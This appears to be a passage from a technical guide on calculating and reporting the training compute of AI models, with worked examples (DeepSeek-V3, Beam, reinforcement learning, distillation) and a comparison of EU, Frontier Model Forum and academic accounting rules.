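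Wang and colleagues use plain 6ND for large multimodal models that turn pictures into tokens and process them along with text. D must then include both image and text tokens. If a separate vision encoder processes the pictures first, it has its own N and D, and the developer should calculate the compute for each part separately and add the results. The same applies to encoder-decoder models for text, in which one part reads the input and the other writes the output. If N covers both parts and D covers both input and output, the factor is closer to three than to six, because each token passes through only about half the weights. However, Wang and colleagues use seven for these models.

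They use six by default for other text models, with a range of five to eight, which one of their appendices widens to 5–12. Some of the higher values could reflect activation recomputation, which can raise the operations a chip performs to nearly eight per parameter per token. Such a range is useful for thousands of models with incomplete descriptions. A developer who knows its model's design can calculate each term instead, and has little reason to use a range that allows the result to double.

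## How is the total worked out from hardware records?

The hardware method avoids most of these complications, because it requires no description of the model's layers or inputs. The formula has only four inputs:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation, or C ≈ G × L × H × U

The European Commission gives the same formula in its guidelines but writes N for the number of chips, which is easy to mistake for the number of parameters.

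### The Commission's two examples

Developers often publish chip-hours, which already combine the number of chips with the running time. For Model B, the image generator with 200,000 hours on A100 chips, G × L is 200,000 × 3,600, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The Commission takes 300 trillion operations per second as the A100's peak speed (Nvidia's own figure is 312 trillion), so with its assumed utilisation of 50 per cent the total is:

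(7.2 × 10^8) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Model H is a language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 hours on H100 chips:

(370,000 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, again assuming that the chips ran at 50 per cent of their peak, which looks far too high for this model. The chip-hours match those of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, according to the model card on NVIDIA's website. With 1 billion parameters, 6ND gives 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of the Commission's total and below the 10^23 threshold that the example is meant to support. If that is right, the chips ran at about 4 per cent of their peak.

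Counting attention would raise the lower figure somewhat, and some of the 370,000 hours may have gone on other work. These may explain part of the gap, but not enough to make 50 per cent plausible. Meta also used the outputs of two larger models in pre-training, as NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 3b for Nv IGI SDK* explains, but the card lists the chip time for producing them separately, so it doesn't add to the gap.

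### When the number of chips changes

If a developer adds or removes chips during training, the Commission's instruction is to apply the formula to each period and add up the results. Utilisation usually changes as well. Suppose a developer uses 4,000 H100s for 20 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and then 8,000 for 30 days at 35 per cent:

| Period | Chip-seconds | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
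| First 20 days | 6.9 × 10^9 | 40% | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Next 30 days | 2.07 × 10^10 | 35% | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Total | 2.76 × 10^10 | | 9.9 × 10^24 |

Three-quarters of the chip time was at the lower utilisation, so the simple average of the two rates, 37.5 per cent, is too high. Using it would give a total of 1.03 × 10^25 and put the model over the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

For a mixture of chip types, the Commission suggests averaging their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works only if all the chips run for the same time. If 1,000 A100s run for 100 days and 1,000 H100s for 10, averaging their speeds overstates the total by 74 per cent, because the slower A100s performed most of the computation. Calculating each type's compute separately and adding the results avoids this error.

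### Three meanings of utilisation

Engineers use the word "utilisation" for three different measurements:

- Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the number of operations that the model's forward and backward passes require, divided by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed.
- Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) has the same denominator but counts every operation the chips executed, including repeats.
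- GPU utilisation, in common monitoring tools, is the share of the time that a chip was running any program at all.

The main difference between MFU and HFU is that only HFU counts activation recomputation. The backward pass needs the inputs that each layer received in the forward pass, and keeping them all takes a lot of memory. Instead, the software can discard them and repeat a layer's forward pass when the backward pass reaches that layer. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per weight per token, so the chips perform eight instead of six. HFU is then a third higher than MFU for the same amount of training.

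The share of time a chip spends busy is a poor measure of how much arithmetic it does, because a chip counts as busy even while its program waits for numbers to arrive from memory or from another chip. A monitoring screen can therefore show nearly 100 per cent when most of the arithmetic units are idle.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 3,000 H100s for 100 days, with full recomputation. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The choice of measurement then decides whether the model appears to exceed 10^25:

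| Measurement | Value | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| MFU | 36% | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| HFU | 48% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Share of time busy | 95% | 2.4 × 10^25 |

The Commission's formula includes the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", which the Commission does not define. An engineer asked for that figure could easily report the busy time. Elsewhere in the same annex, the Commission lists recomputation among the operations that developers need not count, which suggests that it means MFU. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a background study published by the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) define utilisation as the throughput achieved as a percentage of the theoretical peak, which also fits MFU. But they want developers to keep "GPU utilisation logs" in addition to MFU figures, so even there the term seems to have two meanings.

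A developer whose records contain only HFU can convert it to MFU. With full recomputation, MFU is three-quarters of HFU. If the software recomputed only some layers, the conversion depends on which ones, so the engineers have to identify them.

### Peak speed depends on the number format

Erben and colleagues note that a chip typically runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

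Vendors add another factor of two by advertising speeds with sparsity. Some Nvidia chips can skip half the multiplications if half the weights in each small group are zero, and the advertised speed includes the skipped ones. Ordinary training doesn't use this feature, so the estimate should use the lower, "dense" speed, and using the advertised one would double the result. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) works through an example for the GB200, a newer Nvidia chip. Nvidia advertises 360,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for a rack of 72 chips, with sparsity. Dividing by 72 gives 5,000 trillion per chip, and halving that gives the dense peak of 2,500 trillion.

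When a developer hasn't said which number format it used, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit numbers if the chip has special circuits for them, and slower formats for older chips. For MedBERT, a medical language model that took a week to train on a single V100 chip, Epoch AI found that the estimate could change by a factor of four depending on the format and whether the training used those circuits.

Large models now often use several number formats in one training run. The safest approach is to use the same peak speed in the formula that the engineers used to calculate utilisation. MFU is a fraction with the peak speed in its denominator, so multiplying by that same speed cancels it out. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measures training with 4-bit numbers against the 16-bit peak and calls the result "BF16 MFU", after a common 16-bit format. Using the 16-bit peak in the formula therefore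 gives the correct number of operations, whereas the much higher 4-bit peak would give several times too many.

Erben and colleagues suggest a more cautious rule for chips that run several jobs in different formats at once: use the peak speed of the smallest format for all of them, even though this may overestimate the total. Overestimating is reasonable for a regulator looking for models that might be dangerous, but the rule is a poor way for a developer to measure the compute it actually used.

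### Comparing the two methods on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to calculate its training compute both ways. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million hours of pre-training on H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same 16-bit peak. Counting operations gives:

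6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At the 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed:

(2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The first figure is 35 per cent of the second. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and the first figure is only 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak speed. Either percentage gives the same total, provided it is used with the peak speed it was calculated from.

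DeepSeek's engineers later published their own measurements in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They report an MFU of 38.9 per cent if they count only the attention comparisons that causal masking allows, and 43.7 per cent if they count every pair of tokens. Both figures are relative to the 16-bit peak.

These figures are higher than 35 per cent because they include attention. The 6ND rule gives 222 billion FLOP per token. Zhao and colleagues put the total at about 250 billion for sequences of 4,096 tokens, which leaves 28 billion for attention. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, 250 billion per token comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the hardware method with an MFU of 38.9 per cent. Counting the masked pairs too adds roughly another 28 billion per token, which raises the MFU to 43.7 per cent.

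| Method | Total for pre-training |
|---|---|
| 6ND | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 250 billion FLOP per token | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours, 16-bit peak, 38.9% | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours, 16-bit peak, 43.7% | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours, 16-bit peak, assumed 50% | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours, 8-bit peak, assumed 50% | 9.5 × 10^24 |

The best estimate is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which includes attention but not the masked pairs. An outsider who knew the chip-hours and the 8-bit format, and who assumed 50 per cent utilisation, would get more than two and a half times that figure, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

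The close agreement is limited evidence that the total is right, because the two methods aren't independent. Engineers normally calculate MFU by multiplying the operations per token by the tokens processed per second, then dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. Putting that MFU back into the hardware formula recovers the operation count. The comparison can still reveal a wrong peak speed, missing hours or the use of the total parameter count instead of the active one, but a mistake in the engineers' figure for operations per token will affect both methods.

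DeepSeek may have calculated the chip-hours from the training speed rather than read them from a log. It states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported 2.664 million. A total calculated this way would leave out any time lost to failures. Such losses may have been small, since DeepSeek says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

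### Beam, a 2026 model with more interruptions

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) discloses a similar amount about the first open model from the American company Reflection. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as for DeepSeek-V3. Reflection's own count also leaves out attention, which the company estimates added only about 2 per cent in pre-training.

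The pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300 chips. Reflection uses a dense 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second for each chip. At that speed for the whole run, the chips would have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. They achieved far less, and Reflection gives three percentages that help explain why.

The first percentage is the MFU when training was running steadily, which was 21 per cent. The second is the average MFU over all the steps the chips executed. It was lower, at 18 per cent, because the system needed time to get back up to speed after each restart. There were 103 recoveries, and half of them took at least 34 minutes to reach 90 per cent of normal speed. The third is the share of the 21.9 days spent on steps that contributed to the final model, which Reflection calls goodput. It was 77 per cent. The rest of the time went on detecting failures, restarting, redoing lost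 work, and 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else.

The hardware formula needs both the average MFU and the goodput:

(2.6 × 10^25) × 0.18 × 0.77 ≈ 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 8 per cent above the 6ND figure, and rounding and slightly different averaging periods may explain the gap. Using 21 per cent for the full 21.9 days would give 5.5 × 10^24, which is 64 per cent too high. Using the Commission's 50 per cent would give 1.3 × 10^25, which is about four times too high and above the systemic-risk threshold.

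The usual advice to multiply by "the utilisation" is therefore incomplete. An MFU measured during steady training applies only to the time spent training steadily. A developer that uses the full calendar time needs a utilisation averaged over that whole period, with stoppages counted as zero. For Beam, that average was about 13 per cent.

### Choosing a utilisation when nobody measured it

No large training run reaches a chip's peak speed. Arithmetic units wait for data from memory, chips wait for one another across the network, and some calculations can't start until others have finished. For large language models, Epoch AI suggested in 2022 assuming 30 per cent, rather than its 40 per cent for other networks. Published figures varied widely even then, and they still do:

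| Training run | Utilisation |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 25% |
| LaMDA (Google, 2022) | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 39%, or 44% with masked attention |
| Beam, pre-training (2026) | 21% steady, 18% average |
| Beam, later training in 32K contexts | 13.7% |
| Beam, later training in 512K contexts | 7.7% |

Epoch AI's current documentation gives a typical utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent. Epoch AI also found utilisation rising by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but it had estimates for only 22 leading models and considers the evidence weak. Extending that trend from 30 per cent in 2022 would give about 44 per cent in 2026, more than twice Beam's rate. Newer chips don't necessarily bring higher utilisation, because a faster chip is idle more of the time if memory and networks don't speed up to match.

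Beam's MFU of 7.7 per cent for 512K contexts excludes attention operations, because Reflection calculates MFU from the active parameters alone. Using that figure in the hardware formula would therefore leave those operations out of the total. In a single document of that length, attention would more than double the operations. The average increase was probably smaller, because Reflection packed shorter documents together and blocked attention between them.

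Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators. They argue that it is simple, works for any training technique and lets developers keep their models' designs secret. They also cite an earlier finding by Epoch AI researchers that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two. But the hardware method has these advantages only if the utilisation figure is reliable, and a developer normally needs the details of the model to calculate MFU.

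The factor of two doesn't always hold either. Epoch AI's default of 30 per cent would give 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, about a quarter below the operation count, and 7.8 × 10^24 for Beam, more than twice the operation count. An engineer with access to the training logs can look up the number of tokens processed per second instead of guessing.

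## How many operations do reinforcement learning, generated data and distillation add?

The 6ND rule covers only the operations used to train a model on its data. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates much of that data, and in other methods a second model generates or scores it. The extra operations are almost all in forward passes, which take two operations per parameter per token, so a developer can easily calculate them if it knows how many tokens each model processed.

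### Reinforcement learning

In each step, the model first generates several answers, called rollouts, to every prompt in a batch. It writes one token at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, or 2N FLOP. The software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the model doesn't process them again. After scoring the rollouts, the software runs a forward and a backward pass over them to update the weights, which takes the usual 6N FLOP per token.

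Many developers also run the rollouts through a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and penalise the trained model for drifting too far from it. The copy is the same size, so its forward pass adds 2N. Shen and colleagues add up these costs for their chess models:

without a reference model: 2N + 6N = 8N FLOP per rollout token

with a reference model: 2N + 2N + 6N = 10N FLOP per rollout token

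N is again the number of active parameters. For a model with 40 billion of them and 1 trillion rollout tokens, the total without a reference model is:

8 × (40 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

A reference model would raise it to 4.0 × 10^23. Plain 6ND would give 2.4 × 10^23, which leaves out the generation.

As in fine-tuning, the token count for rollouts includes text the model didn't write. Shen and colleagues count the prompt once for each of the eight answers the model writes to it. The count also includes text added during a rollout, such as the opponent's moves in their puzzles or, for a coding model, the files it opens and the results of the tests it runs.

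Some software runs another forward pass, in which the trained model recomputes the probabilities of the tokens it has just generated. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) count this pass in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, where they trained small models on rollouts that the models wrote themselves and another model scored. It adds another 2N, so the totals become 10N and 12N. Shen and colleagues used the same training software, verl, but don't count such a pass, so their totals may be somewhat low.

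### When developers don't train on every rollout

The 8N formula assumes that the developer uses each rollout for exactly one update. Often this isn't so. In GRPO, the method Shen and colleagues used, the software compares each answer's score with the average for the same prompt. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from, and a developer may throw them away. The calculation then needs two token counts:

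compute ≈ 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens used in updates

If the developer of the 40-billion-parameter model trains on a quarter of the trillion tokens it generates, generation takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP and the updates take 6 × 10^22, for a total of 1.4 × 10^23. If it instead uses every rollout for two updates, the total is 5.6 × 10^23, four times as much for the same number of rollouts.

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) keeps these two counts separate and adds a third term for the reward model when a neural network does the scoring. A reward model with R parameters adds 2R FLOP per token. In one set-up, the trained model had 3 billion parameters and the reward model had 7 billion, so generating a token took 6 billion FLOP and scoring it took 14 billion. The updates' share of the total fell from about 72 per cent with automatic scoring to 44 per cent with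 the reward model. Both shares follow almost entirely from the formula, so they are better evidence of how much compute a reward model adds than of how a developer should divide its compute.

Wilhelm and Kao trained adapters and counted each frozen weight in the update as 85 per cent of a trained one, or about 5.1 FLOP per token. The correct count is 4 FLOP when adapters run through the whole model. Reinforcement learning with small adapters and no reference model therefore takes about 6N FLOP per rollout token, instead of 8N when every weight is trained.

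### Long rollouts

Cursor, which makes programming software, says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that rollouts for coding tasks "can span hundreds of thousands of tokens". At such lengths, computing attention can take more operations than multiplying by the weights.

Suppose the 40-billion-parameter model has 60 layers and attention rows of 8,192 numbers, and generates a trillion rollout tokens. If each rollout is 10,000 tokens long, attention adds about 12 per cent, which raises the total from 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If each rollout is 100,000 tokens long, attention adds 123 per cent, which raises the total to 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

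Attention compute grows with the square of a rollout's length, so the context length that gives the right total is the sum of the squared lengths divided by the total number of tokens, not the average length. If nine rollouts have 10,000 tokens each and a tenth has 100,000, the average is 19,000 tokens, but the right figure is about 57,000 because most of the attention compute comes from the long rollout.

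### Why one utilisation figure misleads

Generation uses chips much less efficiently than training does. Each time a chip adds a token to the answers it is generating, it has to read the model's weights from memory, and it performs only two operations with each weight per answer. Much of its arithmetic capacity is therefore idle while it waits for the weights. In a training update, the whole rollout already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights.

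Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same eight A100 chips. Training it on its own rollouts took an estimated 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP and 148 hours. Training it on ready-made answers took more compute, 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, but only 57 hours. The chips therefore averaged about 14 per cent of their 16-bit peak with generation and 43 per cent without it.

The overall utilisation depends on how much time each activity takes. Suppose the 40-billion-parameter model generates at 8 per cent of peak speed and its updates run at 35 per cent. Generation then accounts for a quarter of the operations but takes 59 per cent of the chip time, and the overall utilisation is 19 per cent. Applying 35 per cent to all the chip-hours would give 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 3.2 × 10^23.

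Outsiders have little evidence for estimating hardware utilisation during reinforcement learning. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, but their appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent for the latter. With utilisation anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, estimates of the total operations for the same chip-hours could differ by a factor of 20.

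The hours may also include testing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a search task in which one round of testing took about 68 minutes and one training step about 50 seconds. Testing too often can add 40 to 70 per cent to the running time of such work. The utilisation measured during training doesn't apply to the hours spent testing, just as it doesn't apply to Beam's interruptions.

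### How large is reinforcement learning compared with pre-training?

The public evidence for the largest closed models consists mostly of estimates. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning and related training for o1-high, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, probably used less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. This is a best guess, because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 was based on GPT-4o.

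Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. That estimate may be too high. A fifth of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used in pre-training is enough for about 2.2 trillion rollout tokens at 8N FLOP per token. Over the 8,000 steps that Epoch AI mentions, that is about 28,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens per step, whereas Shen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each used 2,048 per step in their much smaller experiments.

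The highest ratios come from Cursor, which builds its Composer models by training existing models further. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold and that post-training took more compute than pre-training the base model. For Composer 2, Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson saying that only about a quarter of the compute came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* describes a company graphic that attributes about 85 per cent of the compute to Cursor's own training.

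| Model | Later training relative to pre-training of the base model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1-high | Probably under 10% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| R1-Zero | About 20% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Cursor's statement |
| Composer 2 | About 300% | Cursor employee, quoted by Digital Applied |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Cursor graphic, reported by Creeta |

The last two figures cover both reinforcement learning and Cursor's continued pre-training on its own data, and Cursor hasn't said in words how it divided the compute between them. The figures may not apply to companies that pre-train their own models and build them for more than programming.

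Epoch AI also found that compute for this kind of training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. It expected that this training could soon make up most of the total. Growth that fast can't last once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, because it then needs a large share of a company's chips. In a later article, an Epoch AI author calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning "thin".

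Recent disclosures have helped only a little. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's pre-training results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and noted that they don't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. According to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic staff have clarified that most of the year's Claude models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. This caps the total for those models but doesn't show how it divides between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

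Research on how best to divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning doesn't fill the gap. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, Shen and colleagues found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studies a much simplified network, in which the best share first rises and then falls, and pre-training always gets the most. Neither result is much use for estimating the division in a model trained with a billion times as much compute.

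### Generated data

Developers also use existing models to write training data. The compute for this is:

generation compute ≈ 2 × generator's parameters × all tokens generated

The count of generated tokens includes those the developer later throws away. For example, a generator with 40 billion active parameters takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP to write 1 trillion tokens. If the developer keeps the best 200 billion, counting only those would give 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of five. Training a model of the same size on the 200 billion tokens for one epoch takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than generating the full trillion. When the two models are the same size, generation takes more compute than one epoch of training if the developer keeps less than a third of the output.

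The tokens that the generator reads also count. A model that rewrites a 1,000-token document as another 1,000 tokens processes 2,000. The gap between tokens processed and tokens written is larger when a model prepares tasks instead of text. For Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent (a model that works through a task using tools) remove a feature from a working program so that the model in training could learn to rebuild it. The agent may have to read a lot of code to produce one such task, so the number of tasks is a poor guide to the compute used to create them.

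Epoch AI estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training the model. It describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case because so much of the training data came from another model, GPT-4o.

### Distillation

In distillation, a model called the student learns to imitate another, usually larger, model called the teacher. The teacher may write answers for the student to learn from, or it may read existing text and give the probability of each possible next token. Both take one forward pass per token:

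distillation compute ≈ 2 × teacher's parameters × tokens + 6 × student's parameters × tokens

The teacher uses more compute than the student if it has more than three times as many active parameters. In Zhang and colleagues' work, for example, the answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters, and the student had 8 billion. By the formula, generating the answers took a third more compute than training the student. The 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP covers only the student's training, because the answers came from an existing dataset.

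If the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, generating the text and recomputing the probabilities raise the total to 10 × student's parameters + 2 × teacher's parameters per token. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, that is 33 billion FLOP per token, almost half of it from the teacher. The total compute also depends on the length of the answers. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the 8-billion-parameter student's answers after 2,048 tokens instead of 16,384, the same 60 updates took 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP instead of 1.8 × 10^20.

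*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) applies the distillation formula to an 8-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1. Assuming 600 million tokens, it estimates 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP for the teacher and 2.9 × 10^19 for the student. The teacher estimate uses all 685 billion parameters, but R1 has the same mixture-of-experts design as DeepSeek-V3, with only about 37 billion active per token. Counting only the active parameters reduces the teacher's part to 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP and the total from 8.5 × 10^20 to 7.3 × 10^19.

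The token count, on the other hand, may be too low. Wani and colleagues assume an average of 750 tokens for each of 800,000 answers, while Zhang and colleagues' teacher averaged about 15,000 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Wani and colleagues also conclude that distillation takes less than a two-thousandth of the compute of training such a model from scratch. However, the student had already been pre-trained, which they estimate took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and distillation added to that compute.

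Epoch AI lists a third component, the compute used to train the teacher model. The applicable rules determine whether a developer has to report it, as they do for generated data.

### An itemised account

Few developers publish the compute for each part of their work. An exception is O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, who removed text related to biological weapons from their training data to see whether the resulting models would lack that knowledge. A keyword search on ordinary processors picked out suspect documents, and a small neural network, the classifier, then checked them. They list everything that ran on AI chips:

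| Item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Labelling documents with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.5 × 10^19 |
| Generating synthetic data with Llama 3.3 70B | 1.33 × 10^20 |
| Training the classifier | 6.1 × 10^18 |
| Filtering the pre-training data | 6.9 × 10^19 |
| Filtering the data for the final stage | 7.8 × 10^18 |
| Total for filtering | 2.62 × 10^20 |
| Training the language model | 3.14 × 10^22 |

Filtering took 0.83 per cent as much compute as training. Using a 70-billion-parameter model to prepare examples for the classifier accounted for more than two-thirds of that. The filtering itself took little compute because the keyword search had already cleared over 90 per cent of the documents.

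The training figure is higher than 6ND would give. The model has 6.86 billion parameters and processed 550 billion tokens, so 6ND comes to 2.26 × 10^22 FLOP. O'Brien and colleagues use 8.32 instead of 6, which they call an empirical finding. They attribute it mainly to activation recomputation, along with other factors that they don't name. The model's dimensions (32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 2,048) suggest what those factors were:

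| Part of the calculation | Billion FLOP per token |
|---|---|
| Matrices in the layers, at 8 per weight | 51.54 |
| Attention, with masked pairs and recomputation | 4.29 |
| Output table, at 6 per weight | 1.24 |
| Total | 57.07 |

Dividing 57.07 by 6.86 gives a factor of 8.32, which seems to include both the repeated forward pass and the comparisons that causal masking hides. Without them, the factor is about 6.05 and the training total is 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which puts filtering at just over 1 per cent instead of just under 1 per cent.

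Estimating from chip-hours would give a very different result. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 chip-hours, and training took about 15,600. If we assumed the same utilisation for both, filtering would come to 18 per cent of the training compute.

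## Which operations belong in the reported total?

People who write the rules disagree about which operations count as training, so a developer can measure every operation correctly and still not know what total to report. Including filtering would hardly have changed the total for O'Brien and colleagues, because it took only about 1 per cent as much compute as training. In a project that relies on generated data or a large teacher model, the choice of which operations to count can more than triple the total.

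### The rules side by side

The EU AI Act bases its systemic-risk threshold on the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, extends this to activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The European Commission considers a complete list of such activities impossible because methods change so quickly. As a general rule, it asks developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and leave out.

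The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published recommendations for measuring training compute in a May 2024 *Issue Brief*. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) object to several of these recommendations and propose stricter principles designed to stop companies from making their totals look small.

| Operations | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
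|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Count | No rule | Count |
| Public synthetic data | Leave out | No rule | Leave out if others released it for free |
| Discarded branches | Leave out if people only learned lessons from them | Leave out | Count |
| Activation recomputation | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Training the teacher model | Leave out | No rule | Count |
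| Training reward models | Leave out | No rule | Count |
| Evaluations | Leave out if purely diagnostic | No rule | Count, unless only for safety |
| Safety work | Leave out safety testing, count safety training | No rule | Leave out if it only reduces risks to society |
| Number format | Count all formats equally | Count all formats equally | No rule |

Some of these entries are interpretations, because the source doesn't mention the operation by name. The Commission's entry for discarded branches is based on its exclusion of research that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". Its entry for safety training is based on its rule that any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts. Casper and colleagues' entry for reward models is based on their general rule to count all the compute that goes into developing a model.

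The Commission's column applies to the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which is used to identify general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP on private synthetic data that took 3 × 10^22 FLOP to generate. The cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but the developer should compare only the 9 × 10^22 with the lower threshold. Both totals are correct under EU rules, so a developer should state which one it is giving.

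### One project, three totals

Suppose a company trains a large model, the teacher, and uses it to write data for a smaller model that it plans to sell. It also trains a reward model for reinforcement learning, and abandons one branch, a version of the smaller model that it trained with different settings. To save memory, it repeats about three-quarters of the forward pass during pre-training. All figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP:

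| Item | Commission's rules | Forum's rules, without synthetic data | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Private synthetic data | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |
| Discarded branch | – | – | 1.5 |
| Recomputation | – | – | 2.0 |
| Training the reward model | – | – | 0.1 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | 20.0 |
| Total | 10.2 | 9.2 | 33.8 |

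The model's total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP (just over the EU's threshold), 9.2 × 10^24 (just under it) or 3.4 × 10^25 (far over it), depending on which operations are counted. Casper and colleagues' principles give the highest figure if the company built the teacher model itself and did none of the work purely for safety. If the company had downloaded the teacher for free from another developer, the total under these principles would fall to 1.4 × 10^25.

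The middle column depends on how one reads the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations. They do not rule out counting synthetic data, and a developer that counted it would get the same total as under the Commission's rules. The Forum also accepts any approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent, such as ignoring the embedding tables or the routers in a mixture-of-experts model. This could reduce a true total of 1.02 × 10^25 to a reported 9.7 × 10^24. The allowance is harmless for most models, but a developer this close to a threshold should do the full calculation.

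The European Commission asks for two significant figures in a notification, so the company would report its 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP as 1.0 × 10^25, which makes the model look exactly at the threshold. Leaving out the synthetic data would give 9.2 × 10^24, which is well within the Commission's 30 per cent margin of error. But the margin exists because developers may find it hard to make precise estimates, so it doesn't justify leaving out 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP that the company knows it used to generate private data.

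### What the number is for

These differences stem from a disagreement about purpose. The Forum treats training compute as a temporary stand-in for a model's capability, useful until better measures are ready. On that view, counting operations that don't make the model more capable distorts the figure and could impose safety requirements on the wrong models. The Forum also wants all developers to count the same way, so that the requirements are consistent.

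Casper and colleagues want to count everything that went into the project, whether or not the final model strictly needed it. They argue that if a company can avoid regulation by keeping its total below a legal threshold, it has an incentive to move work into whatever category the rules exempt.

Both concerns are reasonable, but how much each one matters depends on the operation. Excluding a type of operation is risky if a developer can use the exclusion to make a model more capable without raising the reported total, and fairly safe if those operations can't improve the model.

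### Recomputation

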